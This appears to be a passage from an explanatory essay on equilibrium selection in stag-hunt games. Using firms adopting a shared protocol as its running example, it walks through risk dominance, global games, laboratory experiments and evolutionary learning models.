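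Risk aversion moves the threshold by changing how firms value the payoffs. If adoption costs 4, joint adoption pays each firm 6 and a lone adopter loses 4, so the threshold is 0.4 and adoption is risk-dominant. If both firms feel each unit of loss twice as strongly as a unit of gain, the loss counts as 8, the threshold rises to 8/14, or 0.57, and defection becomes risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues note that risk aversion generally makes stag hunting harder to justify, though in their experiments a payment scheme designed to make people risk-neutral didn't change how often they hunted stag.

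Risk dominance is also different from choosing the action with the best worst case. By that rule, a firm should defect whenever defecting has a fixed payoff, as in the running example, because a lone adopter gets less. *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction* (Colman, 2003) defines risk dominance by this rule in a note, but Harsanyi and Selten's own test can give the opposite answer. For example, a firm that could gain 9,994 or lose 6 by adopting has a better worst case if it defects, but adopting is clearly the better bet.

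### What should rational firms do?

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. In the running example, universal adoption is payoff-dominant and universal defection is risk-dominant, so choosing between them requires a rule for which criterion comes first. In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first. They assumed that rational players can rely on one another to act in their common interest, and used risk dominance only where payoff dominance did not settle the choice. They admitted in the postscript that their arguments for this ranking were not compelling.

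A common defence of payoff dominance is that if the two firms could talk, they would persuade each other to adopt. Both know this, so they can reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson trace the argument to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, and reply that it comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They want a theory to start from what each player has reason to do alone.

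Van Damme and Carlsson also doubt that the better equilibrium is always the more attractive one. Suppose a bet wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium, and it leaves you both better off than both declining. But you should accept only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will too, and they expect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person.

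The example is persuasive partly because the sums are large. A loss of $90,000 would ruin many households, so some of the hesitation is ordinary risk aversion. With $1 to win and $9 to lose, the threshold is still 0.9, but more people would probably take the chance. But a theory that always puts payoff dominance first implies taking the bet at any stakes, even with a possible loss of a million dollars.

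The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talking might achieve nothing. In van Damme's version of his example, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. A player who plans to hunt hare will therefore urge the other to hunt stag, because that brings 3 instead of 2. Since players would say the same thing whatever they planned, the listener learns nothing from it. Harsanyi and Selten accepted this in their postscript and concluded that players can't be expected to reach the payoff-dominant outcome through talk unless the definition of rationality already includes seeking it.

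Aumann's argument is weaker for the two firms because a firm that plans to defect gains nothing from the other's wasted investment, so it has no reason to pretend it will cooperate.

Colman makes a more basic objection, building on work by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Consider a game in which two players get 6 each if both choose H, 3 each if both choose L, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost anyone would choose H. But a player has reason to choose H only if the other is likely to choose it, and the other is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular even though H is better for both. The same holds for two firms that would both gain if both adopted.

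People do reach H, and Colman discusses two kinds of reasoning that could explain why. In team reasoning, a player asks what would be best for the pair and then does their part. In Stackelberg reasoning, a player chooses as if the other player will foresee the choice and make their own best response to it. A firm that reasons this way compares 4 from adopting with 0 from defecting, and adopts. Both are mainly accounts of how people think, and neither does much to protect a firm if the other defects. In the running example, a firm using Stackelberg reasoning would adopt even if a lone adopter lost 600 instead of 6, because it never considers that the other firm might not follow.

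Risk dominance has a similar gap. Colman points out that a player can't assume the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If even odds lead both firms to defect, and each can follow the other's reasoning, then each is certain that the other will defect, which contradicts the even odds. Harsanyi and Selten answer that the first belief is only a starting point, which the players revise until their beliefs and plans agree. Both firms already plan to defect after the first step, so they stay with defection. Van Damme and Carlsson still consider such starting beliefs somewhat ad hoc. They prefer to derive them from small doubts about the payoffs, which gives the same answer for two players but not always for more.

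Harsanyi later reversed the 1988 ranking and took risk dominance as the criterion that matters. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. It uses these measures to estimate a probability for every Nash equilibrium, then selects the most probable one. The theory therefore starts from what each player separately has reason to do, as van Damme and Carlsson had asked.

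The 1988 theory also requires the answer to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not its setting or history. That is a strong requirement for technology adoption. If an industry has used the old protocol for twenty years, each firm has good reason to expect the others to keep using it, but the payoffs don't reflect that reason.

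## Does slight doubt about the payoffs settle the outcome?

To predict which equilibrium the firms would choose, Harsanyi and Selten had to assume what each firm believes about the other. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme showed that small doubts about the payoffs can replace that assumption. In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that in games with two players and two choices, rational players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. So even tiny errors in the firms' estimates of the payoffs could determine whether they both adopt.

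### Two firms and an uncertain cost

Suppose joint adoption still brings each firm a benefit of 10, but the cost of adopting, which is the same for both, could be anything from −5 to 15. A negative cost means that adopting saves money even for a firm that does it alone, perhaps because the old protocol's supplier is about to end support. Each firm's engineers estimate the cost with an error of up to 0.5 in either direction, all errors in that range being equally likely, and neither firm sees the other's estimate.

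A firm whose estimate is above 10 defects, because on average it would lose money even if the other firm were sure to adopt. A firm whose estimate is 9.9 would gain slightly if the other were sure to adopt, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the other's estimate is above 10, in which case the other defects. The expected benefit is therefore at most 6, so the firm defects. The same calculation rules out adoption for every estimate down to 9.36. Each firm can work this out about the other, so a firm with an estimate just below 9.36 knows that the other will defect at any estimate above 9.36. That rules out adoption down to 8.84, and so on.

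The same reasoning works upwards from low estimates. A firm with an estimate below 0 adopts regardless of what the other does. A firm with an estimate of 0.1 needs only a 1 per cent chance that the other adopts. It adopts too, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the other's estimate is below 0.

| Steps of elimination | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
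| Firms adopt if their estimate is below | 0 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 2.29 | 3.41 | 4.04 | 5 |
| Firms defect if their estimate is above | 10 | 9.36 | 8.84 | 7.71 | 6.59 | 5.96 | 5 |

The two ranges meet at 5. A firm with an estimate of exactly 5 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects a benefit of 5, which just covers the cost. At 5, C/B is also one half, and risk dominance switches from adoption to defection. Both firms therefore defect in the running example, where the cost is 6. If the errors were ten times smaller, each step would be smaller, but the ranges would still meet at 5.

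Both firms in this example know that joint adoption would be profitable, and each knows that the other knows it. But a firm that sees 6 can't rule out that the other has seen nearly 7, a firm that sees 7 can't rule out that the other has seen nearly 8, and so on up to estimates above 10, where a firm defects no matter what the other does. It is therefore not common knowledge that joint adoption is profitable. For that, everyone would have to know it, know that everyone knows it, and so on. Van Damme and Carlsson attribute their result to this lack of common knowledge. They also admit that Rousseau assumed his hunters were much less rational than the proof requires.

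The argument also covers two firms with different costs. In lecture slides on global games, Oyama (2024) shows that when each firm's estimate is at its own switching point, the probabilities the two firms assign to each other adopting add up to 1. Each firm's probability must also equal its own adoption threshold, so the firms switch where their thresholds add up to 1, which is the same risk-dominance test as before.

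### Why every number of other adopters is equally likely

With ten firms, the firm that matters is the one whose estimate is exactly at the switching point. Firms with lower estimates adopt, so this firm needs to know how many of the other nine have lower estimates.

The ten estimates differ only because the ten errors differ. All true costs in a wide range were equally likely beforehand, so the firm cannot infer from its estimate whether its error is high or low. Its error is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so the chance that exactly k of the other nine firms have lower estimates is 1/10 for every k from 0 to 9.

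This belief is very different from expecting each of the others to toss a coin. With coin tosses, the chance that none of the nine adopts is 1 in 512, and about half the time four or five adopt. In the global game, no adopters and nine adopters are as likely as any number in between. If the firm's estimate is much too high, nearly all the others have lower estimates and adopt, and if it is much too low, hardly any do.

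The firm at the switching point therefore compares the cost with the average benefit over all possible numbers of other adopters. In the ten-firm example, the benefit is 10 × k/9 when k of the other nine firms adopt, which averages 5. The firms adopt if the cost is below 5, so they defect at a cost of 6, as in the two-firm example.

A firm can reach the same decision without the elimination. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games: Theory and Applications*, describe a shortcut: estimate the payoffs, assume that every share of adopters is equally likely, and choose the better action. That assumption is correct only for a firm whose estimate is at the switching point. A firm that sees a cost of 6, with errors of at most 0.5, knows that no other firm has an estimate below 5, so it expects no adopters. The shortcut still leads it to defect, because a higher cost makes adopting less attractive.

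*The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) applies this reasoning to renewable energy. Each player chooses between fossil fuels, which have a fixed cost, and renewables, which become cheaper as more players use them. Each user of renewables also brings an environmental benefit to every player, but players have only private estimates of its size. They choose renewables if this benefit plus the cost of fossil fuels exceeds the average cost of renewables over all possible numbers of users.

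Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four countries and fossil fuels cost each of them 6. Renewables cost each user 14 if one country uses them, 12 if two do, 10 if three do and 8 if all four do, an average of 11. With slight doubt about the payoffs, the countries switch only if the benefit to each country per user is above 5, although a joint switch would be an equilibrium at any benefit above 2. At a benefit of 3, they all stay with fossil fuels and each gets −6, whereas a joint switch would have given each of them 4.

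### When eight of ten firms must adopt

In the running ten-firm example, the benefit rises evenly with the number of adopters, which hides a disagreement between theories of equilibrium selection. Suppose instead that the benefit of 10 arrives only if at least eight of the ten firms adopt. Van Damme and Carlsson give formulas for four ways to find the cut-off value of C/B below which firms adopt.

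- **Nash product.** The deviation losses are the same as for two firms, B − C and C, so the cut-off is 0.5, however many firms there are and however many must adopt. The economist Werner Güth proposed a justification in which each firm expects all the others to act alike, but conceded that the rule may miss part of the strategic problem.
- **Harsanyi and Selten's procedure.** Each firm expects every other firm to adopt independently with probability 1 − C/B. If the cost is 4, that probability is 0.6, and the chance that at least seven of the other nine adopt is 0.23. The expected benefit is 2.3, so the firm defects. The expected benefit equals the cost when C/B is about 0.35.
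- **Global game.** Seven, eight or nine of the others must adopt, and each number has a probability of 1/10, so the cut-off is 0.3.
- **Coin tosses.** Güth and a co-author, B. Kalkofen, proposed a rule under which, in these games, each firm acts as if every other firm were equally likely to adopt or defect. At least seven of nine coin tosses succeed with probability 46/512, which gives a cut-off of about 0.09.

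At a cost of 3.2, firms adopt under Harsanyi and Selten's procedure but defect in the global game. At a cost of 4, only the Nash product selects adoption, and at 6 all four rules select defection. How much the rules differ depends on how many adopters the technology needs.

| Adopters needed, of ten | Nash product | Harsanyi and Selten | Global game | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
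| 8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The rules differ in how they relate the other firms' choices. The other firms all make the same choice under Güth's justification, but choose independently under Harsanyi and Selten's procedure and the coin-toss rule. In the global game, their estimates are linked because they all depend on the same true cost.

The difference between 0.35 and 0.3 is small in practice, and it shrinks as the group grows. If thousands of firms are deciding whether to adopt a technology that needs 80 per cent of them, Harsanyi and Selten's procedure and the global game both give a cut-off close to 0.2. The Nash product still gives 0.5, which is hard to believe when so many firms must adopt.

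### What if the doubt takes another form?

The elimination needs a starting point at each end of the cost range. The range of costs at which firms defect can spread down from 10 because firms think the cost might be above 10, which is plausible for a new technology. The range at which they adopt can spread up from 0 only if the cost might be negative, so that a lone adopter would gain. If the cost cannot be negative, doubt still rules out adoption at costs above 5, but below 5 universal defection remains an equilibrium alongside adoption. For a technology that is certain to be useless to a lone adopter, slight doubt can therefore rule out successful coordination but cannot guarantee it.

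For slight doubt to settle the outcome, it must also concern something the firms share. Van Damme and Carlsson give a counterexample in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting an unusually tempting hare. Similarly, suppose ten firms must all adopt to benefit, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding that it can't, perhaps because its budget has been cut. A firm that can adopt expects the other nine to be able to as well with probability 0.99⁹, or 0.91. It is then an equilibrium for every firm that can adopt to do so, for any C/B up to 0.91, compared with a cut-off of 0.1 in the global game. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so this kind of doubt doesn't determine which one occurs. It does rule out adoption in a large enough group, since with 500 firms the chance that all the others can adopt is below 1 per cent.

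Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the kind of doubt to assume depends on the context. If firms are unsure whether a new protocol will work as advertised, they are all estimating the same thing, and the global game fits. If each firm is unsure about its competitors' budgets, it is more realistic to assume independent doubts. Most real adoption decisions probably involve both.

The distribution of the errors matters less, at least for identical firms. According to a table of known results that Oyama reproduces, it never affects the outcome when any number of identical players choose between two actions. It can affect the outcome when there are three or more players who differ. A global game may therefore give no single prediction for a market of firms with very different costs until someone specifies how the errors in their estimates are distributed.

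### Public forecasts

So far, each firm has relied only on its own estimate of the payoffs. In practice, firms also read the same trade press and published cost studies. Morris and Shin add a public forecast, with its own error, to the model and find that firms have a single rational course of action only if their private estimates are accurate enough compared with the forecast.

Suppose all errors follow a bell curve and the public forecast of the cost is 5. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1, private estimates need a standard deviation below about 0.34 to guarantee a single switching point. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, private estimates need one below about 0.09. Halving the forecast's error therefore means that private estimates must be about four times as accurate. If they are less accurate than this, several switching points are possible, as they are when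 everyone knows the cost exactly.

The forecast changes what a firm believes about the others' estimates. A firm whose own estimate is well above the forecast infers that it has probably overestimated the cost and that most of the others have lower estimates. It no longer thinks another firm's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so the argument that fixed the switching point at 5 fails.

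Even when the switching point is unique, a public forecast can move it. Yildiz shows that if the private errors and the forecast error shrink together at suitable rates, the switching point can be anywhere between the two ends, depending on the forecast. In one such case, firms that had read a forecast of about 3.5 would adopt if they now expected a cost below 6, while firms that had read a forecast of 8.2 would adopt only if they now expected a cost below 3. A firm that now expects a cost of 5 would therefore adopt if it had read the first forecast and defect if it had read the second.

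In 2007, Jonathan Weinstein and Yildiz proved more generally that if a choice survives elimination when players know the payoffs, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to theirs under which only that choice survives. Both adopting and defecting survive when two firms know that the cost is 6, so one slight doubt would select adopting and another would select defecting. On this view, van Damme and Carlsson's result comes from the particular doubt they chose.

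Some doubts are more plausible than others. In the case above, a firm can expect a cost of 6 after a forecast of 3.5 only if the forecast was badly wrong, and such errors are rarer when forecasts are more precise. When the cost turns out close to the forecast, firms still make the risk-dominant choice. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem shows that other outcomes are possible under some doubts, but not how often firms would have those doubts. Still, it means that anyone who uses a global game to predict adoption has to defend the game's assumptions about who knows what.

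A single outcome can also emerge when all information is public, provided that payoffs keep changing and firms decide at different times. Banerjee and Wang's *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) applies a theorem of this kind, by David Frankel and Ady Pauzner, to service firms that choose between keeping teams of specialists who work with AI and replacing part of each team with AI. The teams' wages support local demand, so a firm gains more from keeping its team if others keep theirs. All firms see the same random changes in profitability, but each can reorganise only at random dates. As those dates become very frequent, the firms end up with the risk-dominant outcome. They automate if keeping a team pays only when more than half of the firms keep theirs. Better AI can therefore lead firms to automate even when there is still an equilibrium in which they all keep their teams and every firm earns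 more.

### How people chose when the payoffs were uncertain

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. The experiment imitated an attack on a currency, but the students read only about options A and B. In each of 25 sessions, 15 students made 160 choices. Option A paid a fixed amount, either 20 or 50. Option B paid an amount Y, drawn at random between 10 and 90, if enough of the 15 chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer students had to choose B for it to pay out.

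In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw only a private number within 10 of it. Both options can be equilibria over a wide range of Y when the information is public, but with private information the theory predicts a single cut-off above which everyone should choose B.

For example, in one version B paid off at Y = 44 only if at least nine of the 15 players chose it. If every number of B-choosers among the other 14 players is equally likely, the probability that at least eight of them choose B is 7/15. B is then worth 20.5 on average, just above the sure 20 from A. Below 44, ten players are needed, the probability falls to 6/15, and A is better. The global-game cut-off is therefore 44.

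The table shows this cut-off for each version next to the averages from Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*. A lower cut-off means students were more willing to take the risk. "High hurdle" means more of them had to choose B.

| Cut-off for Y | Sure 20, low hurdle | Sure 20, high hurdle | Sure 50, low hurdle | Sure 50, high hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
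| Best for the group | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Global game with tiny errors | 33.3 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| Students, public information | 26.7 | 37.6 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Students, private information | 29.7 | 41.8 | 55.3 | 54.0 |

More than 90 per cent of the students behaved as if they had a cut-off. The cut-offs rose with the sure payment, and when the sure payment was 20, they also rose clearly with the hurdle. But the students usually took the risk at lower values of Y than the theory predicts, which brought them closer to the best outcome for the group. With a sure payment of 50 and a high hurdle, their cut-offs were much closer to 50, the best cut-off for the group, than to the predicted 64. The low-hurdle figures come from only four sessions.

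Heinemann and colleagues found that cut-offs varied across sessions as much with private as with public information, so public information did not bring back the unpredictability that the theory allows. It mainly made students a little bolder, lowering cut-offs by about 3.6 points after adjusting for other differences between sessions. The published version of the study, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), also describes the differences in behaviour as small. An earlier experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found no significant difference between the two conditions. Players in both settled on the choice predicted for private information, but that was also the safest choice, so we can't tell from this result whether they were reasoning carefully or just being cautious.

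The students' boldness may depend on the stakes. In two extra sessions, students received one euro per point for one randomly chosen decision in each half of the session. With a sure payment of 20, the cut-off rose to 46.9 with public information and 56.0 with private information, both above the theory's 44. Each figure comes from a single group of 15, but firms that risk large sums may be more like these students than like those in the other sessions.

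How the game is presented can also affect the outcome. In a two-player investment experiment, Rigos (2022) made a minimal change to what participants saw. With one version, participants raised their probability of investing gradually as the payoffs improved, and their average behaviour matched the risk-dominant equilibrium. With the other, they switched abruptly, and their behaviour was closer to the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

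None of these experiments shows whether people reason through the elimination or use something like the shortcut, because both lead to the same choice when players are identical. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) separated the two by using games with players who differ. The best response to the belief that every share of adopters is equally likely predicted people's choices better than the global game did, and the global game got the direction of some effects wrong. For a market of unequal firms, this crude belief is therefore probably the better forecasting tool, even though the elimination argument no longer supports it.

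## Where does a population end up if its members learn and imitate?

The elimination argument assumes that firms can follow long chains of reasoning about one another. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists and economists use to study how behaviour spreads, assumes only that players see what others have chosen or earned, and occasionally copy a more successful choice or switch to the one that would have earned them the most.

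### Copying what pays

Take a very large population of firms in which a share x has adopted the new protocol, and let each firm deal with randomly chosen partners. An adopter gets Bx − C on average, a defector gets 0, and the average over all firms is x(Bx − C). In the replicator dynamic, the standard model of this kind, the share of firms making a choice grows at a percentage rate equal to the gap between that choice's payoff and the population average. Adopters exceed the average by (1 − x)(Bx − C), so the share of adopters changes at the rate

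x′ = x(1 − x)(Bx − C).

The replicator equation comes from biology, where payoffs stand for offspring, but imitation also leads to it. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) uses a copying rule. Two firms are picked at random, and the second copies the first one's choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the first firm's payoff minus the second's and β measures how strongly payoffs guide copying. If β is small and the population is very large, the share of adopters follows the replicator equation.

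With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6, the share of adopters stops changing at 0, 0.6 and 1. At 0.5 it falls at a rate of 0.25, and at 0.7 it rises at a rate of 0.21. A population at exactly 0.6 would stay there, but one more adopter would send it to 1 and one fewer would send it to 0. The adoption threshold C/B, which is the confidence a single firm needs in order to adopt, is therefore also the unstable point between two basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to a given outcome. Universal defection's basin covers every share below 0.6, and universal adoption's covers every share above it. The risk-dominant outcome is the one with the larger basin.

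Without noise, the initial share of adopters decides the outcome. With a threshold of 0.6, two industries with identical payoffs will end up at opposite extremes if 59 per cent of firms have adopted in one and 61 per cent in the other. A new technology has the worst possible starting point, since nobody uses it yet. Even if 30 per cent of firms have adopted, cutting the cost from 6 to 4 only lowers the threshold to 0.4, so adoption still dies out. Pure imitators stay at x = 0 even if a lone adopter would profit, because there is no adopter to copy.

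Chance can decide which technology becomes standard. Tomohara (2006), in *Which Product Will Survive To Be Standard?*, describes a 1989 model by the economist Brian Arthur in which buyers arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but they all also value a technology more if more people have already bought it. Suppose buyers value their favourite at 10 points more than the other, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once A leads by more than 10 buyers, even those who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another user. The order in which buyers happen to arrive determines which technology gets that far ahead, so the worse one can win.

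### Counting mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added small, recurring mistakes to the learning process, which biologists would call mutations. These mistakes mean that no outcome lasts forever and that the starting point eventually stops mattering. The remaining question is how the population divides its time between the two outcomes.

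Suppose 100 firms each deal with all the other 99. In every period, each firm makes the best reply to what the others did in the previous period, except that with a small probability ε it does the opposite. If all firms are defecting, a few accidental adoptions have no lasting effect, because defecting is still every firm's best reply in the next period. The population switches to adoption only if enough firms make this mistake in the same period.

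A firm gains by adopting if at least 60 of the other 99 have adopted. Leaving universal defection takes 61 mistakes. If only 60 firms adopt by mistake, the other 40 each see 60 adopters and adopt, but the original 60 each see only 59 others and go back, which leaves 40 adopters and then none. Leaving universal adoption takes 40 mistakes, because each remaining adopter then sees only 59 others.

Sixty-one simultaneous mistakes have a probability of roughly ε⁶¹ and 40 have a probability of roughly ε⁴⁰, so the population spends roughly ε²¹ times as long in universal adoption as in universal defection. In *Learning*, Yildiz derives this ratio for a general stag hunt. With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the population spends about 10⁴² periods in universal defection for every period in universal adoption. Only universal defection is stochastically stable in this example, which means that the share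 of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as the mistake rate does.

If the cost falls from 6 to 4, the two counts swap, and adoption becomes stochastically stable even if nobody adopted at the start. However, 40 simultaneous mistakes could take longer to occur than any industry lasts. Mailath and colleagues proved that in large populations the stochastically stable outcome of a two-player, two-choice game is the risk-dominant one. They also found that the payoff-dominant outcome is stochastically stable if both choices have the same worst payoff. A stag hunt never meets that condition, but it holds in the variant where the old protocol fails once the other firm leaves, because the worst payoff there is −6 for either choice.

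The agreement with risk dominance depends on firms interacting in pairs. Robles (1997), in *Evolution and Long Run Equilibria in Coordination Games*, applied the method to games that the whole population plays together. Suppose the benefit of 10 arrives only if at least 80 of the 100 firms adopt. It then takes 80 mistakes to leave universal defection and 21 to leave universal adoption, whatever adoption costs. Universal defection is therefore stochastically stable even if adoption costs 0.01, whereas the global game selects adoption at any cost below about 2. I find the global game's prediction more plausible here, since mistakes that cost a firm almost nothing should be common.

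In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), players have less information. Each one replies to an incomplete sample of others' past choices and occasionally makes a mistake. Suppose buyers and sellers are choosing a protocol, and each looks up 12 of the last 30 choices on the other side of the market. Adopting is worthwhile if at least 8 of the 12 were adoptions. Eight mistaken adoptions on one side can move the market from universal defection to universal adoption, because some firms on the other side may happen to sample all 8 and adopt by choice, and their adoptions then enter the record too. Five mistaken defections can move it back. Defection again takes fewer mistakes to reach, but the mistakes need not happen in the same period, because the record preserves them. Tomohara adds that the result requires a sample of no more than half the record.

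### Rival technologies

An industry often has more than one candidate to replace an old standard. Kandori and Rob (1995), in *Evolution of Equilibria in the Long-Run*, extended the counting method to any number of choices. The winning outcome is the one that takes the fewest mistakes to reach from the others. Their *Bandwagon effects and long run technology choice* (1998) is about competing technologies.

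The second paper relies on the total bandwagon property, which a game has if the best reply to any mix of technologies is always a technology already in that mix (Honda 2015, *Games with the Total Bandwagon Property*). If a game has this property and meets a further technical condition, a technology that is risk-dominant against each rival separately is the long-run choice.

To see why the property matters, suppose firms choose between an old format, a new format and a bridge format that works fairly well with both.

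| Payoff to a user of the… | meeting an old-format user | meeting a new-format user | meeting a bridge user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old format | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| New format | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Bridge format | 8 | 8 | 11 |

The new format is risk-dominant against each of the other two and gives the highest payoff if everyone uses it. But suppose that about 34 of 100 new-format users go back to the old format by mistake. New-format users then average just under 8 and old-format users do much worse, while the bridge format gives 8 against everybody. The whole population therefore moves to the bridge format, which nobody was using. Returning to the new format takes about 43 mistakes, more than the 34 needed to leave it, so the bridge format is stochastically stable.

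A safe old technology can also break the property. Suppose half the firms use one new protocol and half use an incompatible rival, and each protocol costs 6 and is worth 10 times its share of users. Every firm then loses 1, and the best reply is the old protocol, which nobody uses. A contest between two new standards can therefore end with neither in use, which pairwise comparisons would not reveal.

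A half-dominant technology, one that is p-dominant with p equal to one half, wins without any such condition. Honda notes that global games and counting mistakes both select it in two-player games. Neither the new format nor the bridge format is half-dominant, and many games have no half-dominant choice.

In the running example, the safe old protocol wins although everyone would be better off with the new one. So the market does not always select the efficient technology, although Tomohara concludes from this literature that it does, which would leave governments little to do. The conclusion does hold in Tomohara's two-technology example, where mismatched users get nothing whichever technology they chose.

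### Imitators and imperfect learners

The firms in these models know the payoff each choice would bring against the whole population. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, assumed instead that players meet randomly drawn partners and then move towards the choice that actually earned more on average. These two changes make the efficient equilibrium stochastically stable, even if it is not risk-dominant.

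The reason is that a few adopters can meet each other by chance. Suppose that each of 100 firms deals with one random partner per period, and that all of them then copy the choice with the higher average payoff. If everyone is defecting and two firms adopt by mistake, the chance that they meet each other is 1 in 99. If they do, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 0, and the whole population copies them. If everyone is adopting instead, a firm that defects by mistake earns 0 whomever it meets, so defection spreads only if the adopters' average falls below 0. Even if every defector meets an adopter, that takes at least 29 mistakes. When the mistake rate ε is tiny, two mistakes and a chance meeting are far more likely than 29 mistakes.

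Luck in matching averages out in a large market. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, found that the long-run outcome under random matching depends on the population's size and the mistake rate. With a million firms and a mistake rate of 1 per cent, about 10,000 firms adopt by mistake, and only about one in a hundred meets another adopter. Their average payoff is about −5.9, so nobody copies them. Robson and Vega-Redondo's result therefore fits small groups whose members deal with few partners at a time. Luck matters much less for a network that exchanges traffic with all its neighbours at once.

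In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) change the learning process. A firm compares its payoff, plus some random luck, with a fixed aspiration. If the total falls short, the firm abandons its choice and copies a randomly chosen firm, occasionally making a copying mistake. Only one firm revises at a time. After a single mistake, a population can therefore drift out of an equilibrium in many small steps, without needing dozens of mistakes at once.

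Their test for the winner compares how readily firms abandon each choice. For each choice, they average the logarithm of the probability of abandoning it over all possible shares of adopters. The choice with the lower average wins in a large population. In the running example, suppose the probability of abandoning a choice falls in a straight line from 1 at a payoff of −6 to 0 at a payoff of 4. Defectors then always abandon with probability 0.4, which gives an average logarithm of −0.92. When a share x of firms has adopted, adopters abandon with probability 1 − x, which gives an average of −1. Adoption has the lower average, so it wins even though defection is risk-dominant.

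The population ends up at universal adoption because satisfied adopters almost never switch back. When firms jump from one equilibrium to another through simultaneous mistakes, only the width of the basin of attraction matters. When they switch one by one, they also have to overcome the pull back toward the equilibrium they are leaving, and that pull is very strong near universal adoption.

That advantage is fragile. Binmore and Samuelson allow for "background fitness", meaning that a firm sometimes abandons its choice for reasons unrelated to the game. If this happens in 10 per cent of reviews, perhaps because a new manager wants a change, the averages become −0.78 for defection and −0.74 for adoption, and defection wins. However, Binmore and Samuelson prove that the efficient outcome always wins if it is also risk-dominant.

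### When some mistakes are rarer than others

Mailath and colleagues, like Young, gave every firm the same mistake rate in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed how much depends on this assumption. In their game, two players get 8 each in the better equilibrium and 6 each in the worse one. If they mismatch, the player who tried for 8 gets 0 and the other gets 4. The threshold is 0.6, as in the running example, so with equal mistake rates the population spends nearly all its time in the worse equilibrium.

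But players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have less reason to experiment than players stuck in the worse equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman therefore let the mistake rate be ε in the worse equilibrium's basin and ε^a in the better one's. With 100 players, leaving the better equilibrium takes 40 mistakes, which has a probability of roughly ε^(40a). Leaving the worse one still takes 61, which has a probability of roughly ε^61. The better equilibrium prevails if a is above 61/40, or about 1.5. If the mistake rate in the worse equilibrium is 1 per cent, mistakes in the better one would have to be about 11 times rarer.

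Their general theorem applies to any learning process and any division of time among its equilibria that could last if nobody made mistakes. For any such division, some set of small mistake rates, varying with the situation, brings the population's long-run behaviour as close to it as one likes. Counting mistakes therefore rules out none of these long-run patterns without some account of why firms make them.

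The theorem needs mistake rates that shrink at different speeds. If mistakes under adoption are always 11 times rarer, however rare mistakes become overall, the outcome in the limit still depends on the mistake counts of 61 and 40. To reverse the result at a mistake rate of 0.01 per cent, mistakes under adoption would have to be about 126 times rarer. Whether that is plausible depends on the kind of mistake. Firms experimenting on purpose might well stop once they are content, but staff probably misread contracts just as often whichever protocol the industry uses.

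Mistakes that lose more payoff may also be rarer because people take more care to avoid them. In 1998, van Damme and Jörgen Weibull modelled players who weigh the payoff a mistake would lose against the effort of controlling it, and found lower mistake rates in the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) attributes this result to players' attention to payoff losses, not to the control costs. In the running example, a firm that errs alone loses 6 under universal defection and only 4 under universal adoption, so such care would strengthen defection. Who interacts with whom also matters. *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, shows that when players interact only locally, the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected under any given pattern of mistake rates, provided the population is large enough.

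### What a single adopter can expect

A narrower question is whether a single adopter can convert the whole population. In a finite population of Z firms that copy one another and make no further mistakes, all firms eventually make the same choice. If payoffs did not affect copying, each firm's choice would be equally likely to take over, so a lone adopter's chance would be 1/Z. Selection favours the adopter if its chance is higher than 1/Z.

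Under the copying rule from Pacheco and colleagues, let Δⱼ be the adopters' average payoff lead over defectors when there are j adopters. The chance that one adopter converts everyone is then

1 / (1 + Σₖ e^(−β(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ))), with k running from 1 to Z − 1.

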